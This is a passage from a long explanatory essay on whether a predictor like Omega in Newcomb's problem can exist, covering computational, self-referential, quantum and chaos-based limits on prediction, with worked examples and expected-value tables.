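Exactly one of Bob and Alice is right in every case, so if Bob gets his question right 99% of the time, Alice gets hers right only 1% of the time. The devices have to be distinguishable because otherwise it might be impossible for Bob and Alice to face these two questions together.

The theorem still allows one device to predict the other. In Wolpert's example, every square of a grid holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The two particles always point the same way in one row and opposite ways in another. The purple device can choose the row but not the column, and it answers "yes" if the purple particle in the resulting square points up. Whatever the column, it can correctly answer whether the yellow particle points up by choosing the row where the particles match,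 or whether it points down by choosing the row where they are opposite.

The yellow device chooses the column instead, and answers "yes" if the yellow particle points up. To tell reliably whether the purple particle points up, the device would need a column where the particles match in every row. No such column exists, because every column crosses the row where the particles are opposite.

In a set of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, an earlier paper by Wolpert, contains a similar result, that the universe cannot support more than one computer that always predicts the future faster than it happens. So there can't be two Omegas that each infallibly predict everything, including each other. But Newcomb's problem requires only that Omega can predict the agent, who doesn't have to be able to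 predict Omega.

Wolpert's definition of inference counts a device as successful even if it gives the right answer by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because even a lucky device must fail on some questions, but it makes his positive results weaker. Wolpert proved that for any fact with at least two possible values, some device can infer it. Some device can therefore infer whether a given agent will take one box, but it might be right by accident, without using any information about the agent.

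### Alice and Bob with similar computers

Aaronson argues that limits on computation or self-reference cannot stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has a bit more computing power than he does and doesn't tell him her prediction. She can prove afterwards that she knew, for example by letting him open a sealed envelope containing the prediction. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem works the same way, since the agent learns what Omega predicted by opening it.

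Aaronson's reply depends on Alice having the advantage. Suppose instead that she and Bob have equally fast computers. Bob has ten minutes to choose. Alice starts at the same time but must seal her envelope after nine.

If Bob made up his mind years ago, he needs only a few seconds to remember his answer, so Alice has plenty of time to simulate him. She can do this even if Bob has more computing power than she does, as long as she has more than he uses.

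But Bob could use all of it by running rule 30, the automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify, for the full ten minutes and then taking one box if the middle cell is on. Alice will have finished at most nine-tenths of his calculation when she seals her envelope. Unless she knows a shortcut, she can only guess, so her accuracy R is about 0.5, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

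An unfinished simulation can still help Alice predict Bob if he decides in another way. Suppose he considers 20 arguments, two a minute, and takes one box if more than half of them favour it. Alice gets through the first 18. If at least 11 or at most eight of these favour one box, the last two cannot change the result. Otherwise she has to guess, and should choose "both boxes" after nine and "one box" after ten. Even if each argument is equally likely to favour either choice, she will be right about 91% of the time. That is far from perfect, but well above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

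Bob could get a faster computer just as Alice could, so she needs more computing power than he can use on the choice before his deadline, including any machine he can consult. A superintelligent Omega can easily meet this condition if Bob is an unaided human. If Bob is a superintelligence with hardware as fast as Omega's, Omega can be sure of predicting him only if it has a head start, it finds a shortcut, or he spends little of his time on the choice.

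## When the agent also models the predictor

A superintelligent Bob might try to work out what Omega has predicted. His choice would then depend on his model of Omega, while Omega's prediction depends on its model of him. If each of them runs the other's program, neither gets an answer, because every simulation starts another one.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a scene from *The Princess Bride* as an example of two agents modelling each other. Vizzini speculates about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley, trying to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. The scene has the same structure as matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. An agent who wants to prove Omega wrong is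 playing this game with it, because the agent wins if its choice differs from Omega's prediction.

If Omega has far more computing power than the agent, the regress stops when her simulation of Omega runs out of time. It also stops if each program has some chance of acting without simulating the other. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed such programs for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates immediately with a probability of 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is about 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both players cooperate.

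### Agent simulates predictor

A predictor that is weaker than the agent can avoid the regress by reading the agent's program instead of running it. Gary Drescher proposed such a version of Newcomb's problem, called "Agent simulates predictor", in 2010. Suppose the predictor can run 1,000 steps of computation, the agent can run a million, and each has the other's source code.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program to the end and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
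2. She treats the answer as a fixed fact, like the value of 7 × 8. Whatever it is, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so she takes both.
3. The predictor can't run her program to the end, but it can read enough of it to see that she will take both boxes whatever her simulation shows.
4. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she goes home with $1,000.

If she had ignored the simulation and taken one box, the predictor could have seen that in her program too, and she would have had $1 million. The way she used her extra computing power cost her $999,000.

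A predictor that could only simulate would have to guess what this agent will do. Reading her program works better because her long calculation doesn't affect her choice, so "she takes both boxes" is an exact abstraction of her. Reading the program would not work on an agent who ran the same simulation to do the opposite of what was predicted. A weaker predictor can be right about a stronger agent who wants the money, but it can't reliably predict one who wants the prediction to fail.

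*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a post on an AI alignment forum, distinguishes two ways one reasoner can be stronger than another. It can have more computing power, or it can have stronger axioms that let it prove things the other cannot. Suppose Omega has more computing power, but the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that Omega never proves anything false. She can't work out what Omega will predict, but she can prove that it will predict one box if and only if she takes one box. She can therefore prove that one-boxing brings a million, and she can't prove that anything brings more, so she takes one box and gets the million.

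If they swap strengths, the agent can work out what is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes. Omega proves that she will do this and leaves the opaque box empty. Omega is right in both cases, but the agent does much better when she knows that the prediction is correct without knowing what it is.

Another remedy is to decide quickly. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes that she will take both boxes if she hasn't chosen by then. If she chooses one box within N steps, the predictor fills it. But she may not be able to prove in time that one-boxing earns more, because the proof has to mention N. If N is a 30-digit number with no pattern, it takes about 100 bits to write down. Searching every possible proof of that length takes about 2^100 steps, or 10^30, and by then the predictor has already assumed that she will take both boxes. A much larger N can be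 easier for her if it has a short description.

### The number game

A strong predictor can also lose to a weak one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game between a human and a program that can fully simulate him. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

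The program's best reply to any number x is 10 − x. The human doesn't know how the program works, but he has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He writes 9, confident that the program will predict this and write 1. It does, so he gets $9 and the program gets $1.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The human can't simulate the program, but he correctly predicts it from one fact, that it will write 10 minus whatever he writes. Because he relies on that rule, the program may track every neuron in his head and still get only $1. His inability to simulate it therefore only seems to give him an "epistemic high ground". Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev, though a commenter on the post *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* could not find it in the work they cite and claimed to have invented it.

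The program could adopt a policy of always writing 5. A human who knew this would also write 5, and each would get $5. But if he doesn't know about the policy, he will write 9 and neither will get anything. Writing 5 brings him $5 whether or not the program has this policy, while writing 9 brings him $9 if the program gives way and nothing if it doesn't. He should therefore write 9 if he thinks the program will give way with probability above 5/9. So the program's best policy depends on what he believes about it.

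Omega doesn't have this weakness in Newcomb's problem, because it has no money at stake and only has to be right.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Two equally powerful programs can predict each other if they look for proofs instead of running simulations. In an open-source game, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player could do better by changing only their own. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

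| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A program that cooperates gets | 3 | 0 |
| A program that defects gets | 5 | 1 |

CliqueBot does well here. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium. But the equilibrium is fragile, because a single extra space in either program would make both defect.

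*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no program can get it to cooperate while defecting against it.

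When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, provided that the maximum proof length is large enough. This may seem surprising, because each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will, and one might expect this circularity to make both searches fail.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true". According to the theorem, the system can then prove X itself. Let X be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". DupocBot's own text shows that if X is provable, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. So the theorem applies, and X is provable. Leaving aside the limit on length, the proof goes like this:

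1. Take a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then X is true". Any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic has such a sentence.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove X.
3. If X is provable, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so X is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if L is provable, X is true. But that is exactly what L means, so we have proved L.
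5. Since L is provable, X is true.

Neither program ever runs the other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to programs with limited memory and speed. Duclaux and colleagues have checked their results by computer in the proof language Lean. They also gave each program only partial information about the other and found that more information led to more cooperation.

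The two DupocBots predict each other correctly even though neither is stronger than the other. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's limit on mutual prediction, because the questions they face can both be answered correctly.

An Omega that relied on sound proofs would never make a false prediction, but it might not be able to predict every agent. If an agent does the opposite of whatever Omega proves she will do, Omega cannot have a sound proof of her choice. DupocBot can protect itself by defecting when its search for a proof fails, but Omega still has to fill the box or leave it empty.

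Proofs about oneself carry a further risk. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent who proved that she was going to take both boxes could therefore also prove "if I take one box, I will get a billion dollars" and "if I take one box, I will get nothing". Soares and Fallenstein show how a decision procedure that searches for proofs about each option can go wrong in this way when it evaluates the options of a very simple program. The procedure avoids the problem when it reasons about itself. If it proved that it would not choose some option, it could prove that this option leads to the best possible outcome, and it would then choose it, contradicting the first proof. If its axioms are consistent, it therefore never finds such a proof, and it can reason well about its choice partly because it can't rule out any option before it chooses.

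### Reflective oracles

Proofs don't help in matching pennies, because any definite prediction gives the other player a reason to make it false. Two reasoners can still agree on a probability. Wyeth and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will this program choose A with a probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

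Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its probability of taking one box is greater than 0.5, then takes both boxes if the answer is yes and one box if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the program would always take both boxes, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because the program would always take one. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 0.5. The program then takes one box with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

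An agent whose response jumped at 0.5 in the same way left Omega with no correct announcement to make. The oracle avoids this problem by randomising exactly where the jump is, which makes mutual prediction consistent but leaves this program's choice uncertain. If Omega knows only that the program will take one box with a probability of 0.5, Omega's accuracy R is also 0.5.

Nobody could build a device that answers all such questions by a deadline. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to their answers but can never compute how close each one is.

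These oracles can be used to solve an old problem about players who learn to predict each other. A player who starts with a list of strategies the others might be using, and updates on what they do, will learn to predict them if their real strategies are on the list. But the others are also predicting him, so the list must include the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it. For a long time, the only known lists with this property were small. One of them, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains every strategy that cooperates until a set round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever.

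Wyeth and colleagues constructed a list that contains every computable strategy and the best replies. They also proved that some players with beliefs of this kind will almost certainly end up playing nearly the best reply to each other, even if they start without knowing the rules of the game. These players repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to how likely it seems, and act on it for a while.

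### Agents that predict themselves

A self-modelling agent can also use predictions of her own behaviour to decide what to do. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every computable environment it might be in, treats simpler ones as more likely, and plans by searching through all its possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) describes an alternative called Self-AIXI. It learns from its own actions which policy it seems to be following, predicts from this what it will do later, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction.

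Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. One assumption is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. They left the question of which sets of policies meet this condition to later work. Wyeth and colleagues then used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

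*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the division between agent and environment. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they predict their own actions together with their observations. An agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about anyone who runs a similar program. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above and thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability m. Cooperating is worth 3m on average and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, so it should cooperate if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

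Meulemans and colleagues point out that EDT works this way. Such an agent would presumably take one box if Omega predicted it by running a similar program. Meulemans and colleagues also proved, again with reflective oracles, that ideal agents of this kind can predict each other consistently, which they call "infinite-order theory of mind". No computer could run such an agent exactly, because it considers every computable universe and depends on the oracle.

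Agents that learn from experience can misjudge a predictor that resembles them. Some learning programs occasionally try an option at random, so that they never become certain of their own choice. *Embedded Agency* warns that this can go wrong if something else in the environment behaves like the agent. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and chooses at random in 1% of the rounds, while Omega predicts only what she normally does. If she normally takes both boxes, her experiments with one box bring her nothing, because that box is empty. If she normally takes one, her experiments with two bring her $1,001,000. Either way, the experiments favour taking both, so she settles on both boxes and earns about $1,000 a round instead of about $1,000,000.

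### Probabilities for sentences about oneself

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a *logical inductor*, which, unlike a reflective oracle, a computer can run in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. We can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets these prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

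Among other things, this condition means that every price must eventually settle, because if a price kept rising and falling forever, a trader could buy low and sell high again and again. It also means that an inductor that has not had time to calculate a distant digit of π will learn to give a probability of about 10% to the digit being a 7, because a trader could profit from any other price.

The statement can also be about the inductor itself. Suppose we give it a new sentence each day that means "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders profit by buying if the price is well below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and by selling if the price is well above, because it is then false. Over time the inductor learns to price these sentences very close to 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the exact cut-off, because the rules require their orders to change smoothly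 with the price. Once the day is over, the inductor can look up the price and check whether the sentence was true.

A logical inductor could serve as the weaker predictor in "Agent simulates predictor". A commenter on *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* imagines a long series of rounds, with the results of earlier rounds available to both sides. The inductor can't simulate the agent, but it will eventually learn any regular policy she follows. If she always takes one box, it will learn to fill the box, whatever her source code. The commenter concludes that the problem is fair, in the sense that only her policy matters, not how she arrives at it. That seems right for a long series, but a predictor that learns from past rounds may well be wrong in the first one.

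*The Unexpected Clanging*, another forum post, reverses the roles: the agent makes a forecast and Omega makes it wrong. A toy monkey sits in one of two boxes and will clang its cymbal in an hour. Three seconds before the clang, the agent forms her final estimate p of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Omega simulated her whole deliberation beforehand and put the monkey in the first box with probability q = p/2, or with certainty if p is 0 or she has no estimate.

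No estimate is correct, because p = p/2 only if p is 0, and then q is 1. As soon as she settles on an estimate, she knows it is wrong, even though she never acts on it.

The puzzle depends on the jump at zero. A commenter asked why it should matter if she is slightly off, and she can get as close as she likes. If her estimate is 0.0002, the true probability is 0.0001, so she can be almost certain that the monkey is in the second box. If Omega could find out about her estimate only by asking a reflective oracle, the jump would cause no trouble. When p is exactly 0, the oracle can answer that it is greater than 0. If it does, Omega follows the halving rule and sets q to 0, which matches her estimate.

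As in Reaber's finger-snapping example, the agent is the one who can't form a correct belief, so the puzzle gives no reason to doubt that Omega can exist.

### What self-modelling adds to complexity

A predictor can overcome an agent's complexity with more computing power. Self-modelling adds a different difficulty, because the right prediction can then depend on the prediction itself.

Modelling the predictor doesn't always make an agent harder to predict. The agent who simulates her predictor is easy to predict because she takes the same action whatever the simulation shows. A DupocBot can predict its copy because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

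The standard version of Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by giving Omega much more computing power than the agent. If she and Omega are evenly matched, whether Omega can predict her depends on what she wants. If she wants Omega to be right, they may be able to prove things about each other, as the DupocBots do. If she wants it to be wrong, they are playing matching pennies, and the only forecast both can consistently hold is 50%.

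## Physical limits: quantum states, chaos and random choices

With unlimited computing power, Omega could simulate any agent it had an accurate description of, but it would have to get the description first. Aaronson sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether Alice can physically gather the information she needs to predict Bob. He lets her use any technology the laws of physics permit, as long as it doesn't destroy Bob.

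### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

The simplest quantum system is the qubit, for example the polarisation of a photon. Measuring a qubit always gives 0 or 1. Physicists describe its state before the measurement as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² is the probability of 0 and |β|² the probability of 1. The measurement gives one bit and destroys the rest of the information in α and β, so nobody can learn an unknown state by measuring it once.

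If Omega could make many copies of the qubit, it could measure them all and work out α and β. But according to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof for a single qubit is short:

1. Suppose a machine can copy any qubit. It turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩.
2. Quantum processes are linear, so the machine's effect on a combination of states is the same combination of its effects on each. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.
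3. Two real copies would instead be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which equals α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.
4. The two results differ unless α or β is zero, so no such machine exists.

For example, if 0 and 1 are equally likely, measurements of two real copies would disagree half the time, while measurements of the machine's two qubits would always agree.

The theorem applies only to unknown states, because someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again. It applies to Bob's brain because nobody knows how to prepare that brain's state.

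Omega could in principle move an unknown quantum state without learning it. In quantum teleportation, the sender measures the system together with one of a pair of entangled particles, and the receiver uses the results and the other particle to recreate the state. The sender's measurement destroys the original state. Omega could therefore teleport an agent into its laboratory and watch what she did there, but the original agent would not remain to play the real game.

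Even a perfect copy might choose differently from the original, since two systems in the same quantum state can give different results. When a reader raised this, Aaronson replied that the predictor needs only the probability of each choice. Those probabilities are enough for Newcomb's problem, but perfect prediction is possible only if the agent's state makes one choice certain.

### Do choices depend on quantum detail?

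The no-cloning theorem wouldn't prevent Omega from predicting a person's choices if those choices, like the output of a digital computer, didn't depend on the finest details of the hardware.

Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, asks whether all the information needed to predict a person is in "macroscopic" variables, such as the strengths of synapses and the connections between neurons, which could presumably be copied. Some of it might be in microscopic details that nobody can copy. This could be true even if the brain is not a quantum computer, because its ordinary computation might sometimes depend on the state of a single qubit.

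He imagines tiny robots that record the strength of every synapse in a brain and build a second brain to match. If the copy left out something relevant to thinking, the robots would have to record finer details, and they would eventually reach features they couldn't measure without changing them. Nobody knows how small the details that matter to thought are, but the smallest may be many orders of magnitude larger than those features, in which case the robots could stop well before their measurements changed the brain.

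Neurons are noisy. A neuron's firing depends on channels in its membrane that open to let sodium ions in, and standard models treat the opening and closing as random. The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several neuroscientists where this randomness comes from. Christof Koch replied that we don't know how much comes from quantum effects and how much from the ordinary thermal motion of molecules, and Sebastian Seung said it was more a question for physicists. Haim Sompolinsky doubts that such tiny fluctuations play any role in thinking, but he concluded in a review of the evidence that nobody can rule out choices that the brain's prior state leaves undetermined.

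If the noise is only thermal, Omega might try to measure its causes, but AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that this is impossible too. Someone who could track individual molecules could open and shut a small gate to let only the fast ones through, heating one side of a container and cooling the other without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. However, the usual answer to this old puzzle is that the tracker can gather the information as long as it creates at least as much disorder elsewhere, so the second law doesn't obviously rule out the measurement.

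Human vision shows that the body can both amplify quantum events and filter them out. Rod cells respond to a single photon, but the retina doesn't seem to send the brain a signal until nearly ten have arrived, so one photon can change what a cell does without affecting what the person sees.

Neal guesses that some people would choose differently from even a very good simulation of them. This assumes that fine details sometimes affect a choice, such as exactly how someone remembers an event, or how strongly and when she reacts to a passing thought.

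### Freebits

If Omega knows the quantum state, it can calculate correct probabilities despite ordinary quantum randomness. Under Aaronson's "freebit" proposal, which he doesn't claim is true, Omega couldn't calculate even the probabilities.

The proposal relies on what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that people have no agreed way to express as a probability. Almost anyone would give a probability of one half that the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will end in an even digit, but people don't agree on the probability that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. A freebit is a qubit for which even the most complete physical description involves Knightian uncertainty.

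A freebit would have to be a remnant of the universe's initial state that reached us without passing through anything large enough to measure. A photon from a laser doesn't qualify, because Omega could examine the laser and calculate the probabilities for the photon. A freebit would have no such source to examine, and the no-cloning theorem would prevent Omega from learning its state directly. If a freebit reached someone's brain, it might move a few molecules near one sodium channel, which could make one neuron fire, then others, and eventually change a decision.

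Aaronson considers photons from the cosmic microwave background, many of which have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But he notes that the hot early universe that emitted them might itself count as a measurable source, and that someone shielded from the radiation at the bottom of a deep mine would apparently lose her unpredictability. He therefore concludes that these photons can't be the whole explanation.

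The objection Aaronson finds most serious involves a program that converses like a human and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, the program is unpredictable in this strong sense only while the gerbil is connected. It seems absurd that the gerbil should give the program a kind of freedom. He replies that one can remove the gerbil and leave the program intact, whereas the noise in a brain may be inseparable from its thinking.

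The objection is stronger against the claim that freebits explain freedom than against the claim that they would stop Omega. Omega would fail to predict the program whether or not the gerbil contributed to the program's intelligence. But Omega could seal the room with the gerbil outside, whereas it couldn't shut out noise inside an agent's own neurons.

Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture. It would be false if outsiders could predict brains as well as they can predict computers with random-number generators. Much depends on how long a brain takes to amplify a microscopic event into a different action. If it takes days, a freebit that arrives while the agent deliberates comes too late to affect her choice.

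### How far ahead could Omega predict a chaotic brain?

Omega could also fail because of small errors in its measurements, even if nothing is random. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the error after time t is about ε × e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast errors grow. The prediction fails when the error reaches some tolerance δ. Setting ε × e^(λt) equal to δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

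t = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant. Measuring the system ten times more precisely divides ε by 10, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so measuring a million times more precisely would extend Omega's horizon by only about 14/λ.

AI Impacts reports that chaos destroyed one bit of information, doubling the error, every 5 to 10 milliseconds in coupled guinea pig neurons and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of brains during epileptic seizures. The last column of the table assumes an initial error of one billionth of the tolerance.

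| | Time for an error to double | Time gained per decimal digit | Horizon with nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled guinea-pig neurons | 5–10 milliseconds | 17–33 milliseconds | 0.15–0.3 seconds |
| Brain during a seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 1.0–1.7 seconds | 9–15 seconds |

If errors double every 0.4 seconds, predicting ten minutes of brain activity would take about 450 decimal digits of precision. This is only an illustration, because the doubling rate comes from a seizure rather than deliberation, but no plausible improvement in Omega's instruments would make them that precise.

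Ganguly also argues that a predictor can't calculate its own horizon for every chaotic system. The argument covers all starting states and unlimited time, so it doesn't prevent Omega from estimating the horizon for one agent with a deadline.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Beyond about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. A superintelligence could extend such limits a little, but it could not remove thermal noise, quantum uncertainty or every outside influence. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable.

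Chaos could also prevent Omega from using a simplified model of the brain, in which a few variables represent each neuron. Heninger and Johnson point out that this simplification may fail if neurons themselves are chaotic, and the model may then have to include individual proteins. If the proteins amplify still smaller uncertainties, it may have to include atoms.

It is unclear whether brains behave this way in ordinary use. According to AI Impacts, single neurons can behave chaotically in realistic conditions, but connecting them into a network sometimes removes the chaos and sometimes adds to it. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but they switch to a regular pattern when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the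 brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that brains may use chaos to estimate probabilities. If so, chaos could be part of how people weigh up uncertain options, which would make their choices harder for Omega to predict.

A chaotic system can also be easy to steer, since small, well-timed nudges have large effects. An Omega that corrected an agent's brain faster than its errors grew could make its own prediction come true. AI Impacts notes that if the errors start with atoms inside the brain, the nudges would have to be on the same scale. But this would be control, which the rules forbid.

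### Choices that chaos can't change

AI Impacts rejects the claim that all human behaviour is chaotic, because we can predict some of it long in advance. Even if molecules and proteins behave chaotically, their effects may average out at the level of whole neurons. Similarly, chaos among the neurons may not affect the decision.

Errors in a chaotic system stop growing once they are as large as the system's normal range of variation, so chaos doesn't limit how far ahead we can predict an outcome that errors of that size wouldn't change. We can predict that it won't snow in Cairo on a July afternoon a year from now, even though we can't forecast the exact temperature. Similarly, if every state that the chaotic part of an agent's brain might reach leads her to take one box, Omega can predict her choice however far ahead it has to. If a choice can withstand only smaller errors, the horizon still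 applies, and being able to withstand errors a thousand times larger extends it only as much as three more digits of measurement would.

Suppose that an agent's considerations add up to a score, and she takes one box if it is positive and both if it is negative. Noise in her brain adds a random amount to the score, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Omega knows the score without the noise. If she is a settled one-boxer with a score of 3, the noise changes her choice only about once in 740 cases. If her score is 1, Omega is right 84% of the time. If she is wavering, with a score of 0.2, Omega is right only 58% of the time, which is little better than chance.

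### Tossing a quantum coin

Even an agent with a perfectly reliable brain can make her choice unpredictable by using a quantum random-number generator. She could set a Geiger counter beside a weak radioactive source, then take one box if it clicks in the next second and both if it doesn't. Experiments on entangled particles since the 1980s give strong evidence that no hidden pattern determines such quantum results, assuming that influences can't travel instantly across space and that the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of any hidden properties of the particles. If the two outcomes are equally likely, no predictor can do better than R = 0.5 without seeing the future.

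An ordinary coin is less of a problem, because an Omega that simulates the agent and her room might be able to simulate the toss. Neal also considers someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result seems random to her until she does the sum, but Omega can do the sum first.

Writers on Newcomb's problem have proposed several rules for agents who randomise. Under Nozick's rule, anyone who randomises on purpose finds the box empty. Neal finds this as odd as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that the rule penalises an agent for how she reaches her choice, and suggests supposing instead that Omega can predict coin tosses. To predict a quantum coin, though, Omega would have to see the future. Nozick's rule also doesn't cover someone whose neurons are noisy, since she isn't randomising on purpose.

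Aaronson's rule is to fill the box with the same probability p that the agent will take one box. If the two random events are independent, her expected winnings are

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)²,

which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so randomising gains her nothing. Another option, close to one that Neal mentions, is to fill the box whenever p is at least one half. The table gives the agent's expected winnings under each rule.

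| Probability of taking one box | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Fill if p is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $800,200 | $1,000,200 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $200,800 | $800 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Aaronson's rule preserves the original dispute, because EDT recommends setting p to 1 and CDT recommends 0. But it makes Omega less accurate than it could be. When p is 0.8, the contents of the box match her choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a predictor that always predicted her likelier act would be right 80% of the time. The last rule has that higher accuracy, but it rewards randomising. An agent who takes one box with probability 0.51 can expect $1,000,490, which is $490 more than a committed one-boxer gets.

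### Knowing everything about an agent and still being wrong

Neal gives an example in which Omega knows every agent's disposition exactly and is still wrong a fifth of the time. Half of the agents take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. Omega knows which group each agent belongs to and predicts the more likely act.

Out of 1,000 agents, Omega predicts that the 500 in the first group will take one box and the 500 in the second will take both. In each group, about 400 do as predicted and 100 do the opposite. Omega is therefore right about 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.8 for either choice. If the agents' randomising devices are quantum, studying the devices more closely would not improve Omega's predictions.

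Unlike an outsider, an agent in the first group who knows her own probability can work out that Omega predicted one box. For her, the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. This violates Neal's normal requirement that nothing an agent knows should change the accuracy she expects, whichever act she considers. A weaker condition still holds, because before she randomises she expects the prediction to be right with probability 0.8.

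Under EDT, an outsider who knew only that R was 0.8 would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But the agent knows that the box is full, so for her one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. EDT therefore recommends, as CDT does, that she ignore her randomising device and take both boxes. If she were going to do that, however, she would not have been in the first group, and Omega would have left the box empty.

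### Could Omega at least get the probabilities right?

Omega can't be certain what an agent in Neal's example will do, but its probabilities can still be perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the agents it gives an 80% chance of taking one box, 80% do so. Aaronson counts a system as predictable if some possible technology could produce well-calibrated probabilities for its behaviour, to any desired accuracy, without destroying the system.

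Calibrated probabilities also determine the highest accuracy Omega can reach. If an agent takes one box with probability p, Omega's best prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Suppose that 90% of people are settled enough to be 99.9% predictable, and the other 10% will make their more likely choice with probability 0.6. An Omega that knows all of this will be right 95.9% of the time, and nothing else it could learn beforehand would raise its accuracy.

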